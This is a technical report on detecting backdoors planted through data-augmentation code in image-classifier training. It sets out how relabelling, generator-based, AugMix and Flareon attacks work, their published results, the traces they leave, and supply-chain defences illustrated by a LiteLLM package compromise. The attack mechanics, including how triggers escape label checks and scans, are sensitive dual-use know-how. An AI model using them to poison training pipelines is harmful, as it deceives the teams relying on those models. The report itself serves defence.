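# Detecting backdoors hidden in data-augmentation code

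## How augmentation code can plant a backdoor

Data augmentation makes random changes to training examples, such as rotating or blurring an image, to help a machine learning model generalise to new examples. *Albumentations* (2018), which presents an open-source augmentation library, describes augmentation as enlarging a labelled dataset through transformations that preserve the labels. For example, a rotated photo of a dog keeps the label "dog". Teams commonly take augmentation code from such libraries, and Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Augmentation Backdoors* that it often enters a training pipeline without anyone inspecting it. Because this code is meant to alter training data, it is a convenient place to hide a malicious alteration.

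A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an early example, a classifier for US street signs that worked normally except that it classified a stop sign with a special sticker on it as a speed limit sign. A trigger can also be a rotation or slight warp of the whole image. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor by adding altered images with false labels to the training set. Malicious augmentation code gets the same result even when the stored dataset contains nothing false.

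Two percentages describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class (Rance and colleagues call this "trigger accuracy"). *Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022), which describes another attack hidden in augmentation code, defines both as averages over test pairs of an image *x* and its label *y*. In simplified form, if *f* is the trained classifier, *T* adds the trigger and *t* is the attacker's class, clean accuracy is how often *f*(*x*) = *y*, and attack success rate is how often *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*. The attacker wants both to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy is unlikely to be deployed.

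### The path of one image

The example below uses a photograph of a dog from a dataset with ten numbered classes, where 0 means airplane and 5 means dog. Its details follow PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks.

Training code fetches an example from the dataset object by its position. In the sample dataset class in PyTorch's documentation, the function `__getitem__` finds the image file, decodes it into an array of numbers and looks up the label in a CSV file. It then passes the image through `transform` and the label through `target_transform`, if the user has supplied these functions, and returns the pair. According to PyTorch's *Transforms* tutorial, every dataset in TorchVision, the framework's image library, accepts both functions. Rotation, flipping and blur normally go into `transform`.

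The DataLoader then gathers several such pairs into a batch. Some augmentations can only run at this point, because they combine examples. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and mixup blends two whole images. Both also combine the two labels. PyTorch's *How to use CutMix and MixUp* shows them running either in the collation function, which assembles the batch inside the DataLoader, or in the training loop, just after the DataLoader delivers the batch. For each batch, the model then makes its predictions, the loss function measures how far they are from the labels, and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce that distance.

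Third-party code can sit at any of these points, and its position determines what it can reach.

| Where the code sits | What it receives | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| `transform` | One image | The image |
| `target_transform` | One label | The label |
| A wrapper around the dataset | An image with its label | Both |
| The collation function | A list of examples | Images and labels across the batch |
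| A function called after the DataLoader | A whole batch | Images and labels across the batch |
| The loss computation | The model, the batch and its labels | The loss, including terms for extra examples that the code makes itself |

The table describes the intended interfaces, but Python does not enforce them. A package can replace functions elsewhere in the program as soon as it is imported, so a reviewer cannot conclude that a library is safe just because the pipeline passes it images without labels.

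A hard label names one class, such as the 5 for the dog, while a soft label spreads a total weight of 1 over several classes, such as 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for airplane. PyTorch's CutMix example takes a batch of four images with four integer labels and returns the labels as a table of four rows and 100 columns, one column for each class. The standard cross-entropy loss accepts both forms, so training raises no error whichever form the augmentation returns. Rotation and blur are label-preserving augmentations, which should return each label unchanged. CutMix and mixup are label-mixing augmentations, which must change labels to work properly.

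Control over both image and label makes the attacker's task easiest, but either one can be enough. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) presents FLIP, an attack that plants backdoors by corrupting only the labels of a fraction of the training data. It worked on three image datasets, and a version that used soft labels worked better. The experiments did not involve augmentation code, but they show that a function with access only to labels deserves checking.

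An attacker who can change only the images must use a clean-label attack, which leaves every training label unchanged. The idea arose as a way to evade human inspection, because, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) observes, false labels make ordinary poisoned images easy to detect. Stamping a trigger on correctly labelled images has little effect on its own, because the model can already classify them from their normal features and barely learns to use the trigger. The attack therefore also makes those images harder to classify, so that the model relies on the trigger instead.

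The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reserves "clean-label" for poisoned inputs whose labels are still semantically correct. Rance and colleagues also apply the term to an attack in which an image generator receives a handwritten 1 and returns a 0 with a trigger on it, while the label stays at 1 and so is wrong for the new image. This report also calls that attack clean-label. A comparison of labels before and after augmentation would find no difference.

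### A worked example with ten images

The simplest attack that Rance and colleagues describe is a short loop over a batch. For each image and label, the code draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most *p*, the code transforms the image and sets its label to 0. Otherwise it returns the pair unchanged. Suppose *p* is 0.2, the transformation is a 45° clockwise rotation, and the batch holds ten images. The code will poison two images on average. In this example, it poisons the third, a ship (class 8), and the eighth, a dog.

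| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored label | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Rotated? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Label returned | 3 | 5 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | **0** | 7 | 2 |

The batch contains two dogs. The upright one still has label 5, and the rotated one now has label 0, for airplane.

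Some invented but plausible probabilities show how training on these examples can teach a model the backdoor. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Suppose one model recognises objects at any angle. It gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and, when the object is not an airplane, gives class 0 (airplane) a probability of 0.01. Its loss is about 0.105 on each of the eight clean examples and about 4.6 on each of the two poisoned ones, which are rotated and labelled class 0, for an average of roughly 1.0. A second model treats upright images in the same way but gives class 0 a probability of 0.9 whenever the image is rotated, so its loss is about 0.105 on all ten. Training moves the weights towards lower loss, and so towards the second model, which has the backdoor.

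Clean accuracy barely changes because the ordinary test set consists of upright images, and no upright image in the batch has a false label. The model therefore still learns to classify upright images correctly. It also loses little correctly labelled training data, because the code draws new random numbers on every pass through the dataset. A ship that is rotated on one pass will probably be upright and correctly labelled on the next. Over 300 passes, the number Rance and colleagues used, each image would appear upright with its correct label about 240 times at *p* = 0.2.

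Their measurements fit this account. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, clean accuracy was 94.43% without the attack and 94.66% with the rotation backdoor. The share of rotated images assigned to class 0 rose from 10.08% to 100%. It started near 10% because about a tenth of the test images belong to class 0.

Someone who receives a finished model will often test it on held-out data and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. Gu and colleagues (2017) assumed this check and designed their attack to pass it. The check would expose a backdoor only if the trigger were common in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, argue that a model can do well on both the normal task and the hidden task only if triggered inputs are a small part of the normal data, because the two tasks require different answers on those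 inputs. If many of the test photographs were tilted by 45°, for example, the rotation backdoor would lower the measured accuracy.

### Why a scan of the stored dataset finds nothing

Many defences against poisoned data examine the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes data sanitisation as cleaning the training set and removing poisoned samples before training begins. That timing suits an attack like BadNets, which puts false examples in the stored dataset. In the worked example, however, the code creates the rotated ship with label 0 in memory only after training begins. The model trains on it once, and the program discards it with the rest of the batch. The file on disk still shows an upright ship with label 8, so a checksum of the dataset will match its published value, and a person who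 reads every stored label will find them all correct.

Where poison from augmentation code can be found depends on whether the pipeline augments offline or online. *DFCon* (2025), a paper on detecting deepfakes, uses both methods. It applied random transformations to real images and saved 21,335 additional examples for training, which is offline augmentation. It also transformed images at random during training, which is online augmentation. A scan of the saved files could examine any poison introduced by the offline step, but it would miss any from the online step. Examining the online step's output requires capturing batches after the last piece of code that can alter them and before the model trains on them.

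### What the attacker controls and what stays out of sight

Rance and colleagues limit their attacker to what a normal augmentation routine can do. The code processes individual training examples and has no access to the model. Their simplest attack also needs to change labels, and another needs to store information between calls. They consider neither a serious obstacle, because augmentation code is often a wrapper around the dataset object, which can easily do both.

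Qin and colleagues assume even less for Flareon. Their attacker can insert code into the augmentation module but doesn't control the rest of training or know the victim's dataset, model architecture, optimiser or settings in advance. The published payload adds a few lines after a genuine augmentation call. In the NIST taxonomy, the ability to insert this code falls under "source code control", which expressly covers third-party libraries. An attacker might gain this access through a helpful-looking contribution to a project, stolen credentials or a package with a deceptive name.

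Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who hid their attack in the loss computation, note that an attacker working blind cannot measure the resulting models' accuracy or adjust the code after release. The code therefore has to work in settings its author never saw. A rule like "rotate and write 0" easily meets this requirement because it runs on any dataset with numbered classes, but an attacker who does not know the dataset may not know what class 0 stands for.

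The attacker usually also needs someone to present the trigger to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list control over test inputs, as well as training data, among the requirements of a backdoor attack. This is hard to arrange when the trigger is a sticker or an invisible warp, but easy when it is a rotation, which anyone who submits an image can apply. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built backdoors whose triggers occur in unmodified inputs, such as a particular name in a film review.

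### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the augmentation code, the images and labels it returns, and the model trained on them, but each can look clean even when a backdoor is present. The code may be harmless but load a neural network whose weights hold the malicious behaviour, as with the image generator that Rance and colleagues trained. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) later showed that diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, can also carry backdoors into the synthetic training data they produce, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) adds triggers that people cannot see. The returned images and labels may all be ones that legitimate augmentation could have produced, but selected for their effect on training. The trained model passes the usual accuracy test, as the worked example showed, so the defender has to search it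 for an unknown trigger.

In 2022, Rance and colleagues proposed two manual defences against their simplest attack: reading the code of external augmentation libraries and checking the labels of examples after augmentation. They tested neither, but concluded that users need to check both the source and the output of any external augmentation library. Both defences would succeed in the worked example. The code contains a line that sets labels to 0, and comparing the returned labels with the stored ones reveals the changes at positions 3 and 8, since rotation should never change a label.

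They also warned that the label check would be less effective against the version of their attack that uses CutMix as the trigger, because genuine CutMix changes labels too. If an image of a dog comes back labeled 0.7 dog and 0.3 airplane, the change alone is not evidence of tampering. To work out the correct label, the checker has to know which two images the code combined and in what proportions.

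## The known attacks and the traces they leave

Four attacks published in 2022 hide a backdoor in augmentation code. Rance and colleagues built three of them and presented them at a 2023 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Qin and colleagues built the fourth, Flareon. Only the simplest attack changes labels. The others put malicious behaviour into a generator's weights, the choice of random settings, or a slight distortion of the images.

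Rance and colleagues measured their attacks on images at most 32 pixels on a side, and their tables give one percentage for each setting, with no range. The results show that the attacks are possible, but they are weaker evidence of how the same code would perform on large photographs.

### Relabelling transformed images

The attack in the worked example does not depend on rotation. Besides the CutMix version mentioned earlier, Rance and colleagues ran the same loop with four ordinary transformations on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes). Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent.

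| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 / 9.84 | 94.43 / 10.08 | 78.13 / 2.33 |
| 45° rotation | 99.15 / 99.97 | 94.66 / 100.00 | 77.45 / 100.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 99.22 / 100.00 | 94.37 / 100.00 | 77.45 / 100.00 |
| Colour inversion | 99.27 / 100.00 | 94.05 / 98.96 | 77.54 / 95.91 |
| Vertical flip | 98.76 / 98.51 | 92.46 / 98.73 | 74.97 / 91.94 |

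The vertical flip worked least well for the attacker, and Rance and colleagues attribute this to the flip being harder for a model to detect. For example, a handwritten 3 flipped top to bottom still looks like a 3, so the training code gives the model nearly identical images with the labels 3 and 0, and the model loses some accuracy on ordinary digits.

Adding more augmentation is unlikely to help, although other researchers had proposed strong augmentation as a defence against BadNets. Rance and colleagues argue that a transformation applied after the malicious one would not remove it. In their CIFAR training, the rotation attack succeeded every time despite random horizontal flips and translations.

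As the worked example showed, this attack leaves its clearest traces in the code and the labels. The false labels also distort the class counts. With ten equal classes and *p* = 0.2, class 0 keeps its own examples and gains a fifth of the rest, so its share of the labels grows from 10% to 28%. With 100 equal classes, its share grows from 1% to 20.8%. A smaller *p* would make the excess smaller, and an attacker could spread the false labels over several classes, so normal counts don't prove that the code is safe.

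The images contain much less evidence of the attack. Each one is a genuine rotated or blurred picture, and only its label is wrong. The only unusual feature is that every poisoned image is rotated by the same 45°, whereas random rotation normally draws its angle from a range. The attack adds the running time of one ordinary transformation per poisoned image.

The backdoor does not affect accuracy on upright images, but it should clearly lower accuracy on transformed ones. A model trained with honest rotation augmentation ought to recognise rotated objects. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model assigned all rotated images to class 0, so it would score about 10% on a balanced test set of them. This check is inferred from the published result, and it works only if the tester applies the transformation the attacker chose.

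### Hiding the payload in a generator's weights

Some augmentation code produces new images with a neural network, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that makes images and a second network, the critic, that scores how real they look. DAGAN, a 2017 GAN designed for data augmentation, gives the generator a real image and random numbers, and trains it to return a different image of the same class. The pipeline then gives the new image the original's label.

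Rance and colleagues trained the generator normally on handwritten digits other than 1. For a random share *p* of the images of a 1, they trained it to return a 0 carrying a trigger pattern. The label stays at 1, so a classifier trained on the output learns to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1.

The trigger is a simple patch, applied as *T*(*x*) = *x*·*m* + *t*·(1 − *m*), where *x* is the image, *t* is the pattern and *m* is a mask of ones and zeros. The pattern replaces the original pixels where the mask is 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

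The attack was tested on MNIST and on a subset of Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The subset had 50 classes, each with 15 training images and 5 test images.

| Share *p* | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | Omniglot clean accuracy | Omniglot attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25% | 0.00% | 84.14% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 75.91% | 38.60% | 53.10% | 73.33% |
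| 0.50 | 83.30% | 99.65% | 29.66% | 53.33% |
| 0.75 | 60.33% | 85.12% | 26.21% | 100.00% |

Even the best MNIST result lowered clean accuracy by about 16 points, and the Omniglot results lowered it by 31 to 58 points. The Omniglot success rates are all multiples of 1/15, so they may have been measured on as few as 15 test images.

Rance and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because the backdoored DAGAN has a harder task. A clean DAGAN copies an image's features without identifying its class, so it can handle classes that were not in its training data. The backdoored one has to recognise a 1 and then draw a 0 from scratch. However, the 99.25% baseline on MNIST is identical to the one in the rotation experiments, which suggests that the baseline classifier was trained without any generator. If so, some of the loss could come from poor generated images in general, and how much the backdoor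 alone contributes remains unknown.

The results also vary oddly with *p*. On MNIST, a value of one half did better than both one quarter and three quarters on both measures. The split was random, so very similar images of a 1 had contradictory targets. Rance and colleagues think that with an uneven split, the generator learned to add the trigger either always or never, and the remaining examples only disrupted its training.

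This attack is visible in the generated images, but not in the code or a comparison of labels. Anyone who looks through a sample of generated 1s will see zeros with a pattern on them, though Rance and colleagues expect few users to look, since the output usually goes straight to the model. Training the classifier once with the generator and once without it would also show that this augmentation makes it far less accurate, which is reason enough to remove the generator.

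### Later attacks through diffusion models

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 eliminate the accuracy loss. They use diffusion models, which make an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Data-Chain Backdoor* describes a diffusion model trained on images in which every member of one class carried a trigger. The model then produced correct pictures of that class that also contained the trigger. The images match their labels, so a person checking the labels would find no errors.

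With wavy stripes as the trigger, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on equal amounts of real images and images from the backdoored generator reached 94.20% clean accuracy and 99.61% attack success. Clean accuracy was 94.53% with a generator that had no backdoor and 93.8% with no generated images. The backdoored generator therefore gave slightly higher clean accuracy than training without augmentation. Comparing training runs with and without the generator would expose the DAGAN attack, but here it would make the backdoored generator look beneficial.

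The attack was less effective with triggers made of fine detail, which the generator reproduced less well than stripes. One such trigger succeeded 98.79% of the time when placed directly in the training data, but 63.29% when the generator produced it. Success with stripes fell to 76.30% when only half of the target-class images in the generator's training set carried them. These results also required training the generator from scratch. Adapting Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, takes much less computation, but the attack then had a 63.7% success rate with stripes on a ten-class set of larger photographs.

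A fixed pattern that appears in only one class is a trace. Averaging many generated images from each class should cancel most of the varied content and leave the repeated pattern visible. This is also an inference, and averaging would work better for stripes than for a pattern that changes with the image.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* puts the trigger in the compressed numerical description of an image that Stable Diffusion works on, rather than in the pixels. The attack makes a small fixed change to that description partway through generation. The remaining steps help smooth away visible signs of the change before Stable Diffusion decodes the description into pixels. The attack poisoned 20% of the images in the target class.

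The attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average across six datasets, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Success ranged from 98.27% on a small version of CIFAR-10 to 39.91% on a dataset of 196 car types. Three of the six datasets had only 100 real images per class, so these results apply mainly to users who turn to generated images because they have few real ones. The researchers also showed 20 people sets of five images, told them what triggers usually look like, and asked them to pick out the poisoned image in each set. They chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing, so visual inspection is no defence against this attack.

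An automatic check can fail too, even when the image is plainly of the wrong class. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Stable Diffusion altered so that certain words in a prompt make it add a patterned patch and change the subject of the image. These words can be plausible typos. A user who asks for a "ct" instead of a "cat" might get an image of a dog with a patch on it, which the pipeline stores under the label "cat".

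One attack used a patch tuned so that an image-recognition model would classify the picture as a cat. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, found the labelled object in 97.22% of 180 such images, compared with 0.50% of images with an untuned patch. A classifier trained on the data that passed this check still had an attack success rate of 99.76% on CIFAR-10.

The result depended on which recognition model the attackers used for tuning. When they used a smaller one, only 34.80% of the images passed BLIP. A defender's check is therefore safest when the attacker could not have anticipated it. A person looking at the images would still see a dog. Trigger words in the prompts are another trace, but they can be rare. The attack succeeded 50.26% of the time when trigger words appeared in 0.5% of prompts, and 94.21% of the time when they appeared in 2%. A spelling check would find "ct",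 but the attack also worked with correctly spelled words that were common in captions of the target class and rare elsewhere.

### Choosing honest transformations for their gradients

The third attack by Rance and colleagues returns only correct labels and only images that honest augmentation could have produced. It relies on training data affecting a model only through the gradient, the list of numbers the optimiser uses to adjust each weight. If a batch of clean images produces the same gradient as a batch of poisoned ones, the model changes in the same way.

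Shumailov and colleagues used this idea in 2021 in a batch-ordering attack, which alters no image or label. According to Rance and colleagues, the attacker's code arranges clean examples in many random orders and computes the gradient *g* that each arrangement would produce. It then trains on the arrangement whose gradient is closest to that of a poisoned batch, which is the one that minimises ‖*g*(poisoned) − *g*(clean)‖.

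This search can only pick the closest match among the clean batches it tries, as an invented example with two weights shows. Suppose the poisoned batch has the gradient (3, −1), and three clean batches have the gradients (1, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0). Their distances from the poisoned gradient are about 3.6, 1.4 and 4.1, so the code picks the second, even though its gradient is still 1.4 away from the poisoned one.

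AugMix gives an attacker finer control. It runs an image through several chains of simple transformations, mixes the results in random proportions, and blends the mixture with the original. The proportions can take any value, so the attacker's code can repeatedly adjust an initial set to bring the gradient closer to the poisoned one. In the example, the gradient might reach (2.9, −1.1), about 0.14 from the poisoned one. Rance and colleagues used 20 chains, which gives 21 adjustable numbers per image and 2,688 in a batch of 128. Choosing the proportions at random brought no significant improvement, so the attack needs the repeated adjustment.

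The augmentation code has no access to the model that the victim is training, so it trains a stand-in and uses the stand-in's gradients. In the experiment, both models were ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so the published result does not show how well the attack would work when the architectures differ.

Each CIFAR-10 classifier trained for ten clean passes through the data and then on ten manipulated batches. The trigger was a flag-like pattern.

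| Batch size | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Attack success without attack | Attack success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.07% | 79.73% | 13.61% | 84.73% |
| 64 | 83.96% | 79.53% | 12.94% | 89.88% |
| 128 | 83.83% | 79.10% | 10.62% | 95.77% |

The best result, 95.77%, was 5.2% higher than the best from batch ordering, but clean accuracy fell by 4.73 points. Larger batches helped, which Rance and colleagues attribute to the larger number of adjustable parameters. The experiment as described stops after the ten manipulated batches, so it doesn't show how much of the backdoor would survive further ordinary training.

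Those ten batches are a tiny part of the run, since ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take about 3,910 batches of 128. An inspector who captured 100 batches at random from the whole run would have less than a one-in-four chance of including a manipulated one. The images and labels in a manipulated batch would also look normal, because genuine AugMix could have produced each image. Comparing many recorded mixing proportions with the distribution that AugMix should draw from might reveal the selection, but this is an inference from the attack's design.

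The code is a better place to look. The malicious version of AugMix needs a classifier, a loss function and an optimiser, none of which ordinary AugMix needs. It also needs somewhere to keep the stand-in model between calls. Rance and colleagues acknowledge that careful reading of the source could expose the attack. The setting of 20 chains is also unusual, since TorchVision's AugMix uses three by default.

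Running time provides a second trace. The attack made 200 adjustments for each manipulated batch, and each adjustment requires running the batch forward and backward through the stand-in model. Ten batches need 2,000 adjustments, more than half the number of training steps in the ten clean passes, and they all fall in a short stretch at the end. Rance and colleagues call the time noticeable but give no measurement. A log of batch times should show a sharp rise even if the run's average looks acceptable. The processor memory that a second ResNet-50 occupies should also be visible, much as extra model computation can reveal the loss-code attack of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

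Both traces would be weaker if the augmentation legitimately needed to optimise something. Rance and colleagues suggest AutoAugment, which searches for the combination of transformations that gives the best classifier. A reviewer would expect to find a model and a loss function in such code, and would have to work out what the search was optimising for.

The loss of accuracy could also reveal the attack if someone measures it at the right time. A drop of more than four points over ten batches would stand out on a chart of validation accuracy, but it would be harder to notice in a single figure at the end of training, because the user would have no clean run to compare it with.

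### Warping images according to their labels

Flareon also leaves labels unchanged, but it needs no second model and no search. It warps each image slightly, with a different warp for each class. Qin and colleagues call these warps motion-based triggers because each one shifts the image's content by small distances.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the dog photograph have brightness values of 100 and 120, and the warp for class 5 moves the sampling point a quarter of a pixel from the first towards the second. The first pixel becomes 105. The warp shifts the sampling point by other small amounts elsewhere in the image, and the airplane class has a different set of shifts. An ordinary rotation by a few degrees also resamples pixels, so a slightly softened or displaced edge does not indicate tampering.

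A model trained on these images can recognise a dog by its normal appearance or by the class 5 warp. Flareon's warps are more useful to the model than a trigger on one class would be, because they distinguish every class from every other. This probably explains part of Flareon's success.

This backdoor is also more flexible than the rotation attack's, which can only produce class 0. Someone who has the warps can make the model classify an image of a dog as an airplane by applying the class 0 warp, or as a ship by applying the class 8 warp. Qin and colleagues call this an "any2any" backdoor. It helps an attacker who does not know the victim's dataset, because they can wait to choose the target class until the model is in use.

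Qin and colleagues tested Flareon on CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) and tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of a large photograph dataset). They reported that the attack had a high success rate for any choice of target class, preserved accuracy on clean images better than competing attacks that took more control of training, and withstood defences that were recent at the time. A journal version of the paper appeared in 2026 in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data*.

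Flareon's code does not assign to the labels, but it has to read them to decide which warp to apply. It therefore cannot run as an ordinary `transform` that receives only an image, unless it gets the label some other way. A step described as a blur or rotation needs an explanation if it first looks up the image's class. Warps are common in augmentation libraries, so the use of the label is a stronger sign of a backdoor than the warp itself.

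This dependence on the label also shows in the code's output. Given the same dog photograph and the same random seed, Flareon returns slightly different images for label 5 and label 0, while ordinary rotation or blur returns identical ones. The label-swap test looks for this difference, so it can be run without knowing what the warp looks like. Inspecting images one at a time is far less promising, and so is timing the code, because a warp adds only one resampling step.

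### The traces compared

Entries in italics are inferences from how the attack works.

| Attack | Code | Labels | Images | Running time | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling transformed images | Writes to labels in a step that should not need them | Wrong on transformed images; *one class too common* | Genuine transformations | *One transformation per poisoned image* | Within 0.7 points for rotation, blur and inversion; up to 3.2 points lower for a vertical flip |
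| DAGAN | Loads and runs a generator normally | Unchanged | Wrong class, with a trigger pattern | *Same as an honest generator* | 16 to 58 points lower |
| *Data-Chain Backdoor* | *Loads and runs a generator normally* | Unchanged | Correct class, with a pattern on the target class | *Same as an honest generator* | 0.3 points lower than with an honest generator (CIFAR-10, stripes) |
| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* | *Changes the image description during generation* | Unchanged | Nothing that people could detect | *Close to that of an honest generator* | Almost unchanged |
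| Al Nahian and colleagues | *Loads and runs a generator normally* | Match the prompt but not the picture | Wrong class, with a patch that fools an automatic check | *Same as an honest generator* | Higher than without generated images |
| AugMix | Contains a classifier, a loss function and an optimiser | Unchanged | Possible outputs of honest AugMix | Noticeably longer; *concentrated in the manipulated batches* | 4.3 to 4.7 points lower |
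| Flareon | Reads the label to choose a warp | Unchanged | Slight warp that differs by class | *One additional resampling* | Better than under attacks with more control of training |

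## Establishing which code actually runs

The code in an augmentation library's public repository may not be the code that runs during training. Python users normally install a built package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and that package can contain files that the repository lacks. Any other package in the same environment can replace an augmentation function when Python starts. The malicious part may also be in a compiled extension, which contains machine code instead of readable Python, or in downloaded weights, as in the DAGAN attack.

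In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling many language-model services. The official source code for that version was clean. The attack stole credentials and did not poison training, but its code ran whenever Python started in an affected environment, including for any training script. The same method could therefore deliver a malicious augmentation.

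### How the attacker released LiteLLM 1.107.0

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of the attack. In May, LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. On October 10 the attacker used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, and then collected the tokens of two engineers.

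An automated pipeline in its own repository builds LiteLLM's releases. The attacker proposed changing the source it builds from, failed to get the necessary approvals, and then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the new source was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen.

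A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release a version. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21 and stayed there until 13:23. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, points out that this count includes copies fetched by mirrors and automated builds, so the number of infected machines may be much lower.

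### Listing everything that touches a batch

The first step in checking a pipeline is to list every package, compiled extension and weight file that could affect a batch. The list should include all packages in the environment, even those the training script never imports. `pip`, Python's standard installer, can list the packages it installed, but not code copied into the project folder or weights that a program downloads on first use. Searching the file system for compiled extensions (usually `.so` files on Linux and `.pyd` files on Windows) and weight files helps find files missing from that list.

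The list should continue past the augmentation code to the point where the optimiser changes the model. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a system for training and running neural networks. Developers install this type of extension to make models run faster on particular hardware. The malicious one could read images and labels after augmentation and alter gradients before the optimiser used them.

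In laboratory tests, the extension looked for training images with a hidden mark and amplified their effect on the model. One marked image was enough for an attack success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the attacker still had to get that image into the training data. None of five malware scanners flagged the extension, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a compiled file on the list is safe.

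### Pinning versions and hashes

Pinning a version restricts the installer to that version. Hash pinning also records a hash of each package file, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs. With the `--require-hashes` option, `pip` requires a recorded hash for every package it installs, including dependencies.

A signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key or from an approved pipeline. A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was made, which may identify the repository and the automated workflow that built it. The table applies these controls to LiteLLM 1.107.0, with results inferred from the published accounts of the attack.

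| Control | Would it have stopped the malicious version? |
|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | Yes |
| Hash pinning, with hashes recorded before the attack | Yes |
| Hash pinning, with hashes recorded from 1.107.0 itself | No, because the malicious file would match |
| Waiting several days before upgrading | Yes, because PyPI withdrew the file within two hours |
| Checking that the official pipeline signed the release | No, because it did |
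| Checking that an attestation names the official workflow | No, because the attacker used that workflow |
| Checking that an attestation names the correct source repository | Only if it recorded the source that the workflow fetched, and the user noticed the hyphen |

Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, recommends both hash pinning and a delay of a few days. The two work well together because a hash only fixes which file a team installs. A team that created its hash list during the attack would have kept installing the malicious version from any internal mirror that had saved it.

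An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, also shows the value of pinning. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) describes two malicious versions that stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. Users of the official Docker image (a ready-made software environment) were not affected because its dependencies were pinned, according to a company statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. In October the attacker also replaced the Docker images, including the one named `latest`. A name like `latest` can point to a new image at any time, so a team should pin an image by its digest, a hash of its contents.

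LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. Park lists signed Docker images and Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that lets a designated workflow upload packages without a stored password. These measures guard against packages uploaded from outside the official pipeline. But in October, LiteLLM said, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. In November the company stopped signing with a stored key, which removes the risk of key theft, but the October attacker had not needed to steal the key.

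None of these controls would stop a library's author from publishing a malicious augmentation. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point about signing, which authenticates a package but does not verify what it does to the numbers in a training run. Similarly, hashing a generator's weights can show that they have not changed since a team downloaded them, but not that they were safe then.

### Comparing the installed package with its source

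PyPI usually offers a package as both a source distribution, which contains the source code, and a wheel, which is a built archive that `pip` unpacks into place. The reviewer should compare the wheel with the repository, because `pip` normally installs the wheel. Extracting the wheel as an ordinary archive instead of installing it avoids running any code inside.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) shows why the choice of archive matters. The only suspicious addition to the source distribution was the line `data = "cook"` in a settings file. This line configured the build tool to copy the `cook` folder into the wheel, but the folder was missing from the source distribution. The wheel contained three additional files, `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`, and listed them in its inventory. No public commit in the official repository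 contained the folder or the added line.

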